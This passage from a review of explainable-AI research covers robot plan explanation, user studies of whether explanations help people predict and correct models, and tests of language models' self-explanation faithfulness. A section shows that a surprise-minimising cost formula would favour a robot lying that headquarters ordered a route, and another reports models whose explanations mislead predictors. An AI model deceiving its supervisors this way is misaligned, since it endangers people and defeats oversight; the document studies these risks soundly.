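α × C(π) + β × C(E) + γ × C_IE(π, Mᴿₕ + E)

The first term is the cost of the plan, the second is the cost of communicating the explanation, and the third is a penalty for whatever the observer still finds inexplicable after hearing it. Here α multiplies the whole cost of the plan, while in MEGA's formula it multiplies only the cost above that of the robot's best plan. This doesn't change which plan is selected, because the cost of the best plan is fixed. If the designer forbids any remaining surprise, sets β to 1 and counts each fact as one unit, the formula gives the same result as MEGA.

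For the damaged building, we set all three weights to 1. Each fact told carries a penalty of w, and an unexplained detour carries a penalty of p.

| Cost per fact (w) | Penalty for surprise (p) | Detour with both facts: 16 + 2w | Clear the corridor: 20 | Silent detour: 16 + p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | **18** | 20 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 22 | **20** | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 22 | 20 | **18** |

The robot should explain itself if the radio link is good and its supervisor is likely to halt a robot that behaves oddly. If the link is poor and she is likely to halt it, the robot should do what she expects. If the link is poor but she doesn't much mind surprises, it should take the detour and say nothing. Telling her only one fact is never the best choice, because it adds w without reducing the penalty.

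*Expectation-Aware Planning* reports a similar pattern in a larger building, where most of the robot's actions cost 10. When a message cost 1, the robot took its own best route and sent two messages. When a message cost 100, it chose a route through a door that the commander believed was locked, and sent only one. The robot didn't need to mention the door, because the commander would see it open. When the researchers penalised remaining surprise instead of forbidding it, the robot took the same route and sent no message.

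The door example shows that robots can sometimes explain themselves through their actions. They may then need to send fewer messages, but only if the operator is watching at the right moment and draws the right conclusion.

### What people did in the search task

Chakraborti and colleagues also tested how people respond to the trade-off. Twenty-seven people played the commander of a search robot on a computer. Each saw 12 maps with a route drawn on them and judged whether each route was the best one available. The participant's map might differ from the robot's. On half the maps, the route was the robot's best. On the rest, it was usually either an explicable route, which was optimal on the participant's map, or a balanced route, which was less efficient than the robot's best route but needed less explanation.

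Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could spend 5 points to see an explanation, which corrected their map. They had also been told that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible.

| Route | Average cost | Average number of facts to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
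| Explicable | 16 | None |

People asked for explanations much less often when the route was explicable. They asked about balanced routes roughly as often as about the robot's best routes, which makes sense because both looked wrong on their maps. The benefit of a balanced route was its shorter explanation.

But people still asked about explicable routes almost a third of the time. The scoring may explain this. Someone certain to be right after an explanation earns 45 points by asking, so answering without one is the better choice only for people who are at least 93% sure. People also didn't ask for an explanation of 20–25% of the routes that should have looked wrong, so they were evidently not the perfect planners the theory assumes. The researchers found two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other, and suggest that a robot should learn the right α for each person.

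The evidence is thin because the comparison between kinds of route rests on two maps, with 13 responses for explicable routes and 12 for balanced ones. The paper also reports 382 responses, although 27 people with 12 maps each could give only 324. A bigger limitation is that the study shows when people want an explanation but didn't test whether they could predict the robot's next move. Since every route was sound, it also can't show whether explanations help a supervisor notice a faulty route.

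### Predictable motion and legible motion

So far we have assumed that the supervisor knows where the robot is going. If she doesn't, she may learn very little about its goal from the route she would have expected had she known it. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes two properties of motion that people tend to confuse. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if she knew the goal, while legible motion reveals the goal early to an observer who doesn't know it.

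This sense of "predictable" is narrow and close to what planning researchers call "explicable". Legible motion makes a robot more predictable in the everyday sense, because an operator who has worked out the robot's goal can foresee much of what it will do.

The two properties conflict when several goals are possible. Suppose the search robot is crossing a hall towards the right-hand of two staircases, each 10 metres away. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the observer assumes that robots prefer efficient paths. Taking efficient to mean short, she asks how much distance the robot would have wasted so far if it were heading for each staircase. If both were equally likely at the start, the probability of each is proportional to exp(−waste), where

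waste = distance travelled + shortest distance left − shortest distance from the start

| Path over the first 4 metres | Shortest distance left (right, left staircase) | Waste (right, left staircase) | Probability of right staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right staircase | 6.0 m, 7.1 m | 0 m, 1.1 m | 75% |
| Angled further to the right | 6.9 m, 9.1 m | 0.9 m, 3.1 m | 90% |

Exaggerating the turn makes the robot's goal clearer but adds 0.9 metres to its path. Dragan and Srinivasa's predictability score here falls exponentially with path length, so the angled path scores only about 41% as much as the straight one. Experiments in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) found that making the goal clear and moving predictably can also conflict in practice.

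*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports studies in which exaggerating a robot's motion helped people read its intent, but only up to a point. When the motion became too unexpected, people became confused and less confident. The paper's planner therefore limits how unexpected the motion can be.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested both kinds of motion with 18 people who filled tea orders alongside a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. People coordinated better with predictable motion than with motion that only avoided collisions, and better still with legible motion. They also rated whichever motion was easiest to work with as the one that best matched their expectations. A follow-up study suggested that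 this effect disappears when people don't need to infer the goal. Asking operators whether a robot behaved as expected may therefore measure how useful its behaviour was to them rather than how well they foresaw it.

The robot could also say where it is going. Sreedharan and colleagues extend their formula to cover this option, in which one message naming the goal replaces the exaggerated movement. In the hall, the message would be worth sending if it took less effort than driving 0.9 metres. They also suggest that a robot could commit to doing some tasks in a set order, such as searching the ground floor before the stairs. The supervisor could then foresee more of its behaviour without hearing any reasons.

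Research on legible motion now extends to learned motion planners, as in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025). But little work has examined how legibility affects the corrections people give when supervising a robot, according to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025).

### If the robot misjudges its observer

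All these calculations depend on the robot's estimate of what the observer believes. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the supervisor already knows about the gap in the wall. With w = 1 and p = 8, it will tell her only about the debris and expect a total cost of 17. But she will still be surprised, so the real cost is 25, which is worse than explaining properly, clearing the corridor or saying nothing.

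Chakraborti and colleagues reply that a robot can plan and explain only with what it knows. Sreedharan and colleagues describe ways to improve the estimate. If the robot has enough judgements from similar people, it can learn which steps they find explicable after particular messages. Or it can assume that the operator doesn't know certain facts, wait for her to propose an alternative, and reveal just enough to show why that alternative won't work.

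*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) has the operator add constraints to the planning problem by asking questions. If the supervisor asks why the robot isn't taking the corridor, the planner can find a plan that uses the corridor and report that its cost is 20, compared with 16 for the current plan. This requires a much less detailed model of her beliefs, but she has to notice the detour and spend time asking about it. She may also still want to know why using the corridor raises the cost.

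### Choosing the weights

The formula measures the robot's effort, the use of a radio link and a person's confusion on one scale, so someone has to decide their relative weights. With p = 8, the robot switches from explaining to clearing the corridor when w reaches 2. The two options cost almost the same near that point, so a small error in w does little harm there. Underestimating the penalty p is worse. If w is 3 and the robot takes p to be 2 when it is really 8, it will make the detour silently at a true cost of 24, when clearing the corridor would have cost 20.

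Counting facts is also a crude way to measure how much effort an explanation takes to understand. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the same plan can have several smallest explanations, and that people value them differently even though they are equivalent in theory. Sreedharan and colleagues want the communication cost to include the difficulty of understanding, but designers would have to measure that difficulty for their own operators.

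The calculation can also mislead the robot if it covers only one trip. Suppose plaster keeps falling in the corridor, so the robot has to clear it on every trip. With w = 3 and p = 8, clearing has the lower total for a single trip, 20 against 22 for explaining. Over two trips, clearing totals 40 and explaining totals 38, because the supervisor needs to hear the facts only once. A robot that compares the options one trip at a time will never give the explanation that would save effort later.

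Explaining everything at once can overwhelm people. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned new manoeuvres from a software update. It could reveal a few of them at a time and otherwise keep to its old behaviour, even where that is less efficient, until its user has caught up.

### Explanations that remove surprise but are false

An explanation can end the supervisor's surprise without being true. Suppose the robot could satisfy her by claiming that headquarters had ordered it to use the gap. With w = 3 and p = 8, this lie would give a total of 19, lower than any honest option. But she would still think the corridor was clear, and she might send a firefighter into it.

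MEGA would not produce this lie, because every correction it considers brings the observer's model closer to the robot's. *Expectation-Aware Planning* likewise requires every message to agree with the robot's model. This safeguard is effective, but designers have to impose it, because a formula that rewards only low cost and low surprise would allow the lie. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a machine able to change people's beliefs could also deceive them, and doubt whether people want AI systems to tell even white lies.

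A robot can also mislead people by accurately reporting what its model contains when the model is mistaken. If its sensors misidentify thick smoke as debris, it will report debris, and the supervisor will stop being surprised, even though her surprise was the only sign that something was wrong. Sending a camera image with the message would let her check, though the image would take longer to transmit and inspect. Acting as expected can also hide faults, because the supervisor sees nothing unusual.

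Even true explanations leave things out. MEGA corrects only the commander's mistaken beliefs that affect the current plan, to avoid overloading her. A mistaken belief it leaves uncorrected might matter to her next decision, such as where to send a second robot.

### Carrying the result over to learned systems

The theory assumes a planner with an explicit list of facts and actions. Neural networks have no such list to compare with the observer's beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues propose collecting concepts that the user understands, such as "blocked" or "on a ladder", and training classifiers to recognise them. The software then tries actions in a simulator to learn what each one requires, in the user's terms. Because the classifiers make mistakes, the software also estimates how likely each finding is to be true. It can also detect when the user's concepts are not enough to explain a decision.

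This could produce a readable description of the task, but the description may not give the real reason for the robot's choice. A planner's choice follows from its model, so the facts in its explanation determined the plan. A network that has learned to steer may avoid the corridor because the floor is dark, even if debris would also have been a good reason. An explanation based on the debris would then describe the building correctly but be unfaithful to how the network made its choice. Engineers can check for this by removing the debris in a simulator and seeing whether the robot takes the corridor.

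To test whether the trade-off carries over, researchers could randomly assign operators to one of four versions of a learned robot. One version would always act as expected, another would always explain its own best plan, a third would stay silent, and a fourth would use the formula to choose between these. Some of the robots would have hidden faults, and some would start with a wrong estimate of what their operator believed. Researchers would measure how well the missions went, how accurately operators predicted the robot's next move, and how many faults they caught. Strong support for the formula would require its version to complete missions better than the others without making faults harder to catch. If operators were less surprised but missed more faults, designers would be wrong to treat surprise only as something to reduce.

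## Whether explanations help people predict a model and catch its errors

Researchers usually test explanations on people in one of two ways. They ask people to predict a model's output, or they give people the model's advice, some of it wrong, and see when people follow it. An operator has to predict the model and catch its errors, and an explanation that helps with prediction may not help with catching errors.

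### Predicting the output

Hase and Bansal ran their forward and counterfactual tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews by whether they were positive, or people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation, except for ten who returned to try a second.

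- LIME listed five features of the input with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- The decision-boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- The prototype method showed the most similar case the model had learned from, and the features that made it similar.
- The composite method combined the other four.

Before they saw explanations, the students predicted 63% of the outputs correctly for film reviews and 71% for income records. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw explanations. The first two columns of figures and the last two split the same responses in different ways. Bold marks statistically significant changes.

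| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are significant, and chance would produce one on average if none of the explanations worked. But the margins of error are mostly around ten points either way, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of five points. The results are therefore weak evidence either way on whether explanations help.

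The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal compared these ratings with the students' answers in the counterfactual test. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for income records was almost the same. Ratings may therefore be weakly related to usefulness, but they are not a safe basis for choosing an explanation. The composite explanations were among the highest rated for both kinds of data, yet they improved predictions about income by only 0.3 points.

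Some students said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the explained examples when making predictions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people a better chance to learn. Its 173 participants, recruited online, each had a 90-minute session with a model that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. After guessing the model's verdict, participants edited the review to make the model less confident and watched its output change as they typed. After every two practice reviews, they completed a test review without explanations. Each person saw the model's response to an average of about 225 different texts.

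Explanations still did not improve their predictions. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. One of the models was linear, with one weight for each word. People who saw the weights during practice correctly predicted 54.5% of its verdicts, compared with 53.1% for people who didn't. For BERT, a neural network that processes text, people predicted 57.1% correctly without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with them, and none of the differences was significant.

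The result for the linear model is surprising because researchers usually consider such models readable. Each weight has a clear meaning, but to predict the model's output for a 100-word review, a person would have to remember the weights and add them up.

Explanations helped some people change BERT's verdicts. One group practised with a list of the 20 words most typical of each verdict and with highlights in the review. Both came from a linear surrogate that gave the same verdict as BERT on 88.2% of a large set of other reviews. In the test, without these aids, this group reversed BERT's verdict on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had practised without explanations and 7.7% for people who had practised with LIME.

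Yet the group with the word lists predicted BERT's verdicts no better than the others. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between words and verdicts without understanding how all the words combine. This supports global explanations, but mainly for operators who need to influence a system's output. An operator who needs to predict the output has to know how the influences weigh against each other.

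The content of an explanation may also matter. Explanations helped people predict Kenny and colleagues' self-driving car, but saliency maps did not help with Towers and colleagues' Pac-Man agent. The car's display described things like a nearby cyclist, which people can reason about more easily than a coloured patch on a screen.

### A readable model and an overpriced flat

People can predict a model's output from its formula if the formula is short enough. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats, with the same predictions for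 all the ordinary ones, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each flat before they saw its answer. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed much closer to the model's predictions than the others, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations according to the reported test statistics. But people who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worse than people who saw no formula.

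The researchers had also planted an error. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms a flat had. Near the end, participants had to price an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued far too highly. People who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in this experiment and about 0.3 in the second, in which 750 people saw prices typical of the whole United States.

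Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this happened partly because participants' guesses about the model influenced their own estimates. People who saw the two-feature formula correctly expected a high prediction and may have started from it. People without a formula seem to have assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low a prediction. That mistake may have led them to a more sensible price.

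The people with the short formula predicted the model best, but they were worse at correcting its largest mistake than people who could not see how it worked. This is a problem for anyone who judges an explanation by how well it helps people predict the model.

Two further experiments suggest that the formula also distracted people from the flats themselves. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the flats themselves before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, 800 people didn't have to guess the model's output, so those guesses could not have influenced them. The formula again made people less likely to correct the model, by about 0.35 standard deviations. But when a message told them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant.

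An operator with little time may benefit more from a warning that a case is unusual than from seeing how the model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to give such warnings, although it could recognise only the kinds of unusual case it had learned to detect.

The researchers themselves could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the misleading flats. A readable model seems to help people who can study it beforehand, such as developers or operators in training, more than people who have to read it while pricing a flat.

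### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Many studies have reported that explanations make people's decisions more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed a group of these studies and found that in each one the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

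Bansal and Wu's team, which included researchers from the assembly-line game study, therefore ran new experiments with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged beer and book reviews, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw the words that LIME highlighted reached 88%. No kind of explanation, including those written by a person, made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the recommendation and confidence in any of the tasks.

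These averages hide two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. An invented example with 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, shows how the effects can cancel out. It assumes only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer.

| What the person sees | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Errors caught, out of 20 | Right decisions, out of 100 |
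|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 50% | 10 | 78 |
| An explanation that persuades | 90% | 70% | 6 | 78 |
| An explanation that helps people discriminate | 85% | 30% | 14 | 82 |

The persuasive explanation leaves the number of right decisions unchanged, but the person catches four fewer errors. If missing an error does more harm than rejecting good advice, as it often would with a machine that can injure people, the explanation has made the operator worse at the job.

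Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the recommended answer improved decisions by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task themselves and learned to rely on it less. Explanations therefore often cause over-reliance, but not always, and the effect may be weakest on tasks where people need the least help.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) partly confirms the pattern. It compares predictions shown alone with predictions that a language model explained in different styles. People relied more on the AI when they had explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People also took much longer over the most persuasive explanations, which is a drawback for an operator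 who has to decide quickly.

A second study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations in ordinary language slightly improved appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The improvement was 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined all its data into one recommendation, and 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

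The gain may simply reflect greater agreement with an AI that is usually right. If the AI were right 80 times out of 100 and people accepted five percentage points more of its advice, whether right or wrong, they would accept four more right recommendations and one more wrong one, and their score would rise by three points. But participants did not become measurably worse at overruling wrong advice, so the result is milder than the one for beer reviews.

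Greater agreement can be useful when people ignore good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible, long-form explanations without checking the reasoning, and proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. This makes sense if the software can tell whether the distrust is justified. Otherwise, it would show these persuasive explanations to an operator who had just noticed a fault.

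### Pooling the studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with no help, but that comparison includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. When compared with predictions alone, predictions with explanations improved performance only slightly, based on 7,706 participants.

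Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller still. Haag also found that the type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it scored features, gave a counterfactual or showed similar examples. Each type includes good and bad explanations, so some may still work better than others, but developers have little reason to expect better decisions just from switching type.

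Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much its users trust it. The size of this correlation can't be compared directly with the effect of explanations on accuracy, because trust and accuracy are different measures. But if explanations increase trust without much improving users' decisions, a developer who surveys users about trust will overestimate how much the explanations help.

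### Whether convincing explanations are worse for prediction

An explanation might convince people but make them less able to predict the model. A plausible reason is that people may find an explanation more convincing if it is short and fluent and names a single cause, whereas accurate prediction often requires accounting for exceptions, interactions and uncertainty.

The factory alarm from earlier, which sounds when the estimated risk is above 0.5, shows how this could happen. If the display gives the reason as "the machine is hot", the operator will expect the alarm to sound for any hot machine. But it will stay silent for a machine that is hot and not vibrating, because the risk is only 0.3. If the display instead gives the reason as heat and vibration together, and adds that neither would have been enough alone, the operator can predict what the alarm will do for each combination of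 heat and vibration. The second message is only slightly longer, and people might find it just as convincing as the first.

The experiments mostly show a lack of correlation between how highly people rate explanations and how well they predict the model, which is weaker evidence than a trade-off would be. In Hase and Bansal's data, higher ratings might go with slightly better predictions, slightly worse ones or no difference. People don't always prefer brevity, since the composite explanations in that study were the longest, combining four methods, and were also among the best rated. Brevity harms prediction only if the model is more complicated than its explanation. In the housing experiments, the model used only two features, so the short formula left nothing out, and it led to the best predictions.

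A comparison in Bansal and colleagues' study comes closest to a direct test. One version of the explanation highlighted only the words that supported the AI's recommended answer, and another also highlighted the words that supported the alternative. The one-sided version led to better decisions when the AI was right and worse ones when it was wrong. Participants were less likely to call the two-sided version helpful, even though it offered some protection against the AI's errors.

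Even this result is only suggestive, because the two versions did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and nobody tested whether participants could predict the AI. A third, adaptive version gave both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. As intended, it made people agree less with uncertain recommendations, but it did not significantly improve their decisions.

The 2026 study of persuasive explanations varied how persuasive the explanations were and measured how people used the model's predictions, but it too did not measure whether people could foresee them. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a convincing explanation can make people worse at rejecting bad advice, but does not yet show that the features that make an explanation convincing also make a model harder to predict.

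### Whether the participants were poor stand-ins for operators

Defenders of explanations can reply that these studies are weak evidence about trained operators. Most of the participants were students or online workers who spent about an hour on a task that didn't matter to them. An operator may use the same system for years and could learn, for example, that a certain kind of explanation usually accompanies a mistake.

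Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this reply in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*. They re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The typical study had a single session with no practice and about 30 decisions. Only ten of the 74 gave participants feedback on whether their decisions were right, and people can hardly learn when to trust an explanation without it.

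Berger and colleagues measured synergy in standard deviations, as the performance of the person and AI together minus that of whichever did better alone. When participants had explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, it was +0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In studies without explanations, they found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

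This is the best argument that the usual experiments underestimate explanations. But no study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

The other weakness is that positive synergy may not come from the explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, participants judged beer and book reviews with an AI's help and learned after every decision whether they had been right. Participants and the AI together did better than either alone, but they did just as well when participants saw only the AI's confidence, with no explanation. Some operators also can't get such feedback. A parole officer who keeps a prisoner in custody, for example, will never find out whether that person would have reoffended.

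The tasks may also be poor substitutes for professional work. Participants in these experiments could usually only accept the AI's answer or give their own, while professionals can do much more. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about how they would use an AI system's recommendations, and recorded 60 different actions, such as calling a pharmacist or talking to a colleague. If an explanation prompts a doctor to call the pharmacist, the doctor may catch an error she would have missed in an online experiment.

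However, these were interviews about a mock-up of a screen, so they show what professionals think they would do but can't show whether they would catch more errors. One doctor said that information about the variables the model had used would probably make them trust the application more, which is the effect that worries critics of explanations.

The defenders' reply that students are a poor guide to operators applies equally to favourable results, such as LIME's gain of 11 points on income records. It is a good reason to test trained operators, but it is not evidence that they would do better.

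### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would need people who have had time to learn a system, and a system whose behaviour the researchers already know. For example, it could train machine operators on a simulated factory alarm for several weeks. The alarm would depend on interactions between signals and would sometimes be wrong. Researchers would randomly assign the operators to one of four displays, all of them accurate:

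- the alarm's recommendation and its confidence;
- the same, with added text about the machine that says nothing about how the alarm works;
- the same, with a short explanation that names one cause;
- the same, with an explanation that also gives the exceptions and interactions.

The text added to the second display would be as long as the fuller explanation, to control for the effect of having more to read. Half the operators in each group would learn after every case whether they had been right. This would allow a comparison between operators with and without feedback, which is missing from Berger and colleagues' collection.

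All the operators would rate their display, predict the alarm's output for new cases and decide whether to follow its advice. The prediction test would include many exceptions, and the researchers would count separately how often operators accepted right and wrong advice. They could also reveal information in stages, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does, to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. But people who priced the flats before hearing about the model dealt with its errors differently, so some operators should see everything at once, as they would at work.

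The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/d² people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.35, like the one in the last housing experiment, would require about 130 operators per display, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would require 400. Few factories have that many operators, so researchers might have to recruit from many sites or train newcomers.

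There would be a real trade-off if operators with the single-cause explanation rated it more highly and followed more of the alarm's advice, but predicted the exceptions less well than operators with the fuller one. If operators liked the fuller explanation just as much and predicted better with it, the problem would be the explanations that researchers have tested so far. If neither explanation helped operators catch more errors than confidence and feedback did, their employers would do better to spend the money on practice. If operators with the fuller explanation predicted the alarm better but caught no more of its errors, a prediction test alone could not show whether an explanation helps operators supervise more safely.

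## Whether language models' own explanations predict what they do

Operators can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will reply with a self-explanation in fluent prose. LIME and SHAP probe a model from outside, but a self-explanation comes from the same network that produced the answer.

That could be an advantage, because the network may contain information about its decision that no outside tool can access. It could also be a weakness, because language models learn from human-written text, which includes many justifications, so a model can produce the reasons a person would give whether or not they affected its answer.

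Suppose the hospital replaces its ventilator software with a language model that reads a patient's record and writes, "Not ready, because her breathing rate is too high." The clinician can use this explanation to predict the model's behaviour only if a lower breathing rate would change the model's answer. The explanation may be medically sound even if the answer would stay the same.

### From planted cues to prediction

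Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added cues to their prompts to push models towards particular answers, and found that the models' explanations often didn't mention the cues. This kind of test can expose an explanation that leaves out a real cause only if the model follows the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that newer models increasingly ignore such cues. The tests can then catch few omissions, even if the explanations are no better than before.

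Yanda Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations instead, but without a baseline.

An explanation can also leave out information that an observer needs to predict the model's next answer. In one of their examples, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The model's answer depends on its estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't cover, so a wrong prediction here is not evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

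### The normalised gain

Mayne and colleagues set out to avoid both problems. Their test works as follows.

1. A language model reads a short description, such as a patient's age and test results, answers a yes-or-no question about it and explains the answer.
2. The researchers choose another case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features.
3. A predictor, which is also a language model, sees the first case, the answer to it and the new case. It predicts how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
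4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

Because the cases come from real data, they rarely include the medically impossible patients that some earlier methods produced. Keeping the cases similar also reduces the dollar-bill problem.

A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the simulatability gain by the room for improvement:

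normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add nine of a possible 30 points, which is a normalised gain of 0.30. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 0.30. A normalised gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

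The score measures only the net effect of the explanations. If they raise the number of correct predictions from 70 to 79 out of 100, they could have corrected nine errors and caused none, or corrected 15 and caused six. An operator would care about the difference, because the second set of explanations leads people to get six predictions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases covered health, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictors, each model's explanations improved predictions of its behaviour, with gains ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 points across models. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

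For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly to measure this effect. They found that a perfect predictor could have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall from 100% has some other cause.

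The smallest models explained themselves worst, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. Operators therefore have reason not to assume that a newer or more capable model will give them more informative explanations.

### When every predictor is wrong

The averages combine very different results across subjects. The normalised gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Explanations by Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized model, of its moral choices made predictions much worse, with a score of −30.4%.

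In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying that the numbers were equal and that it should follow a principle of not intervening. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect it to continue with the sexes reversed as well. But when the four women were straight ahead, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

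Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. Across the ten models whose rates they list, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 7% for the leading ones. These figures have no baseline and include cases in which all five predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation, so explanations may have caused the mistakes less often than this.

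After reading GPT-5.2's explanations, the average predictor was wrong in about 18% of cases, and all five were wrong together in 7.7%. The other four therefore shared roughly two fifths of a typical predictor's errors. A vote among the five would not have caught these errors, which limits how well several models can check one another.

The misleading explanations don't look like a systematic attempt to hide prejudice. In the income data, changing race, sex or age made almost no difference to how often they occurred. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when the new case differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly struggle to put into words how they use complicated evidence. That is still a problem for supervision, because complicated evidence may be what a clinician most wants explained.

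### Whether the model knows something special about itself

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible commentary on an answer would help a predictor as much as the model's own explanation. They replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Predictors did better with the original explanations in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in each. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations.

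A staff-turnover case shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In the new case, the employee had more education and had stayed longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they read the explanation from the model they were predicting, and wrong when they read the other model's.

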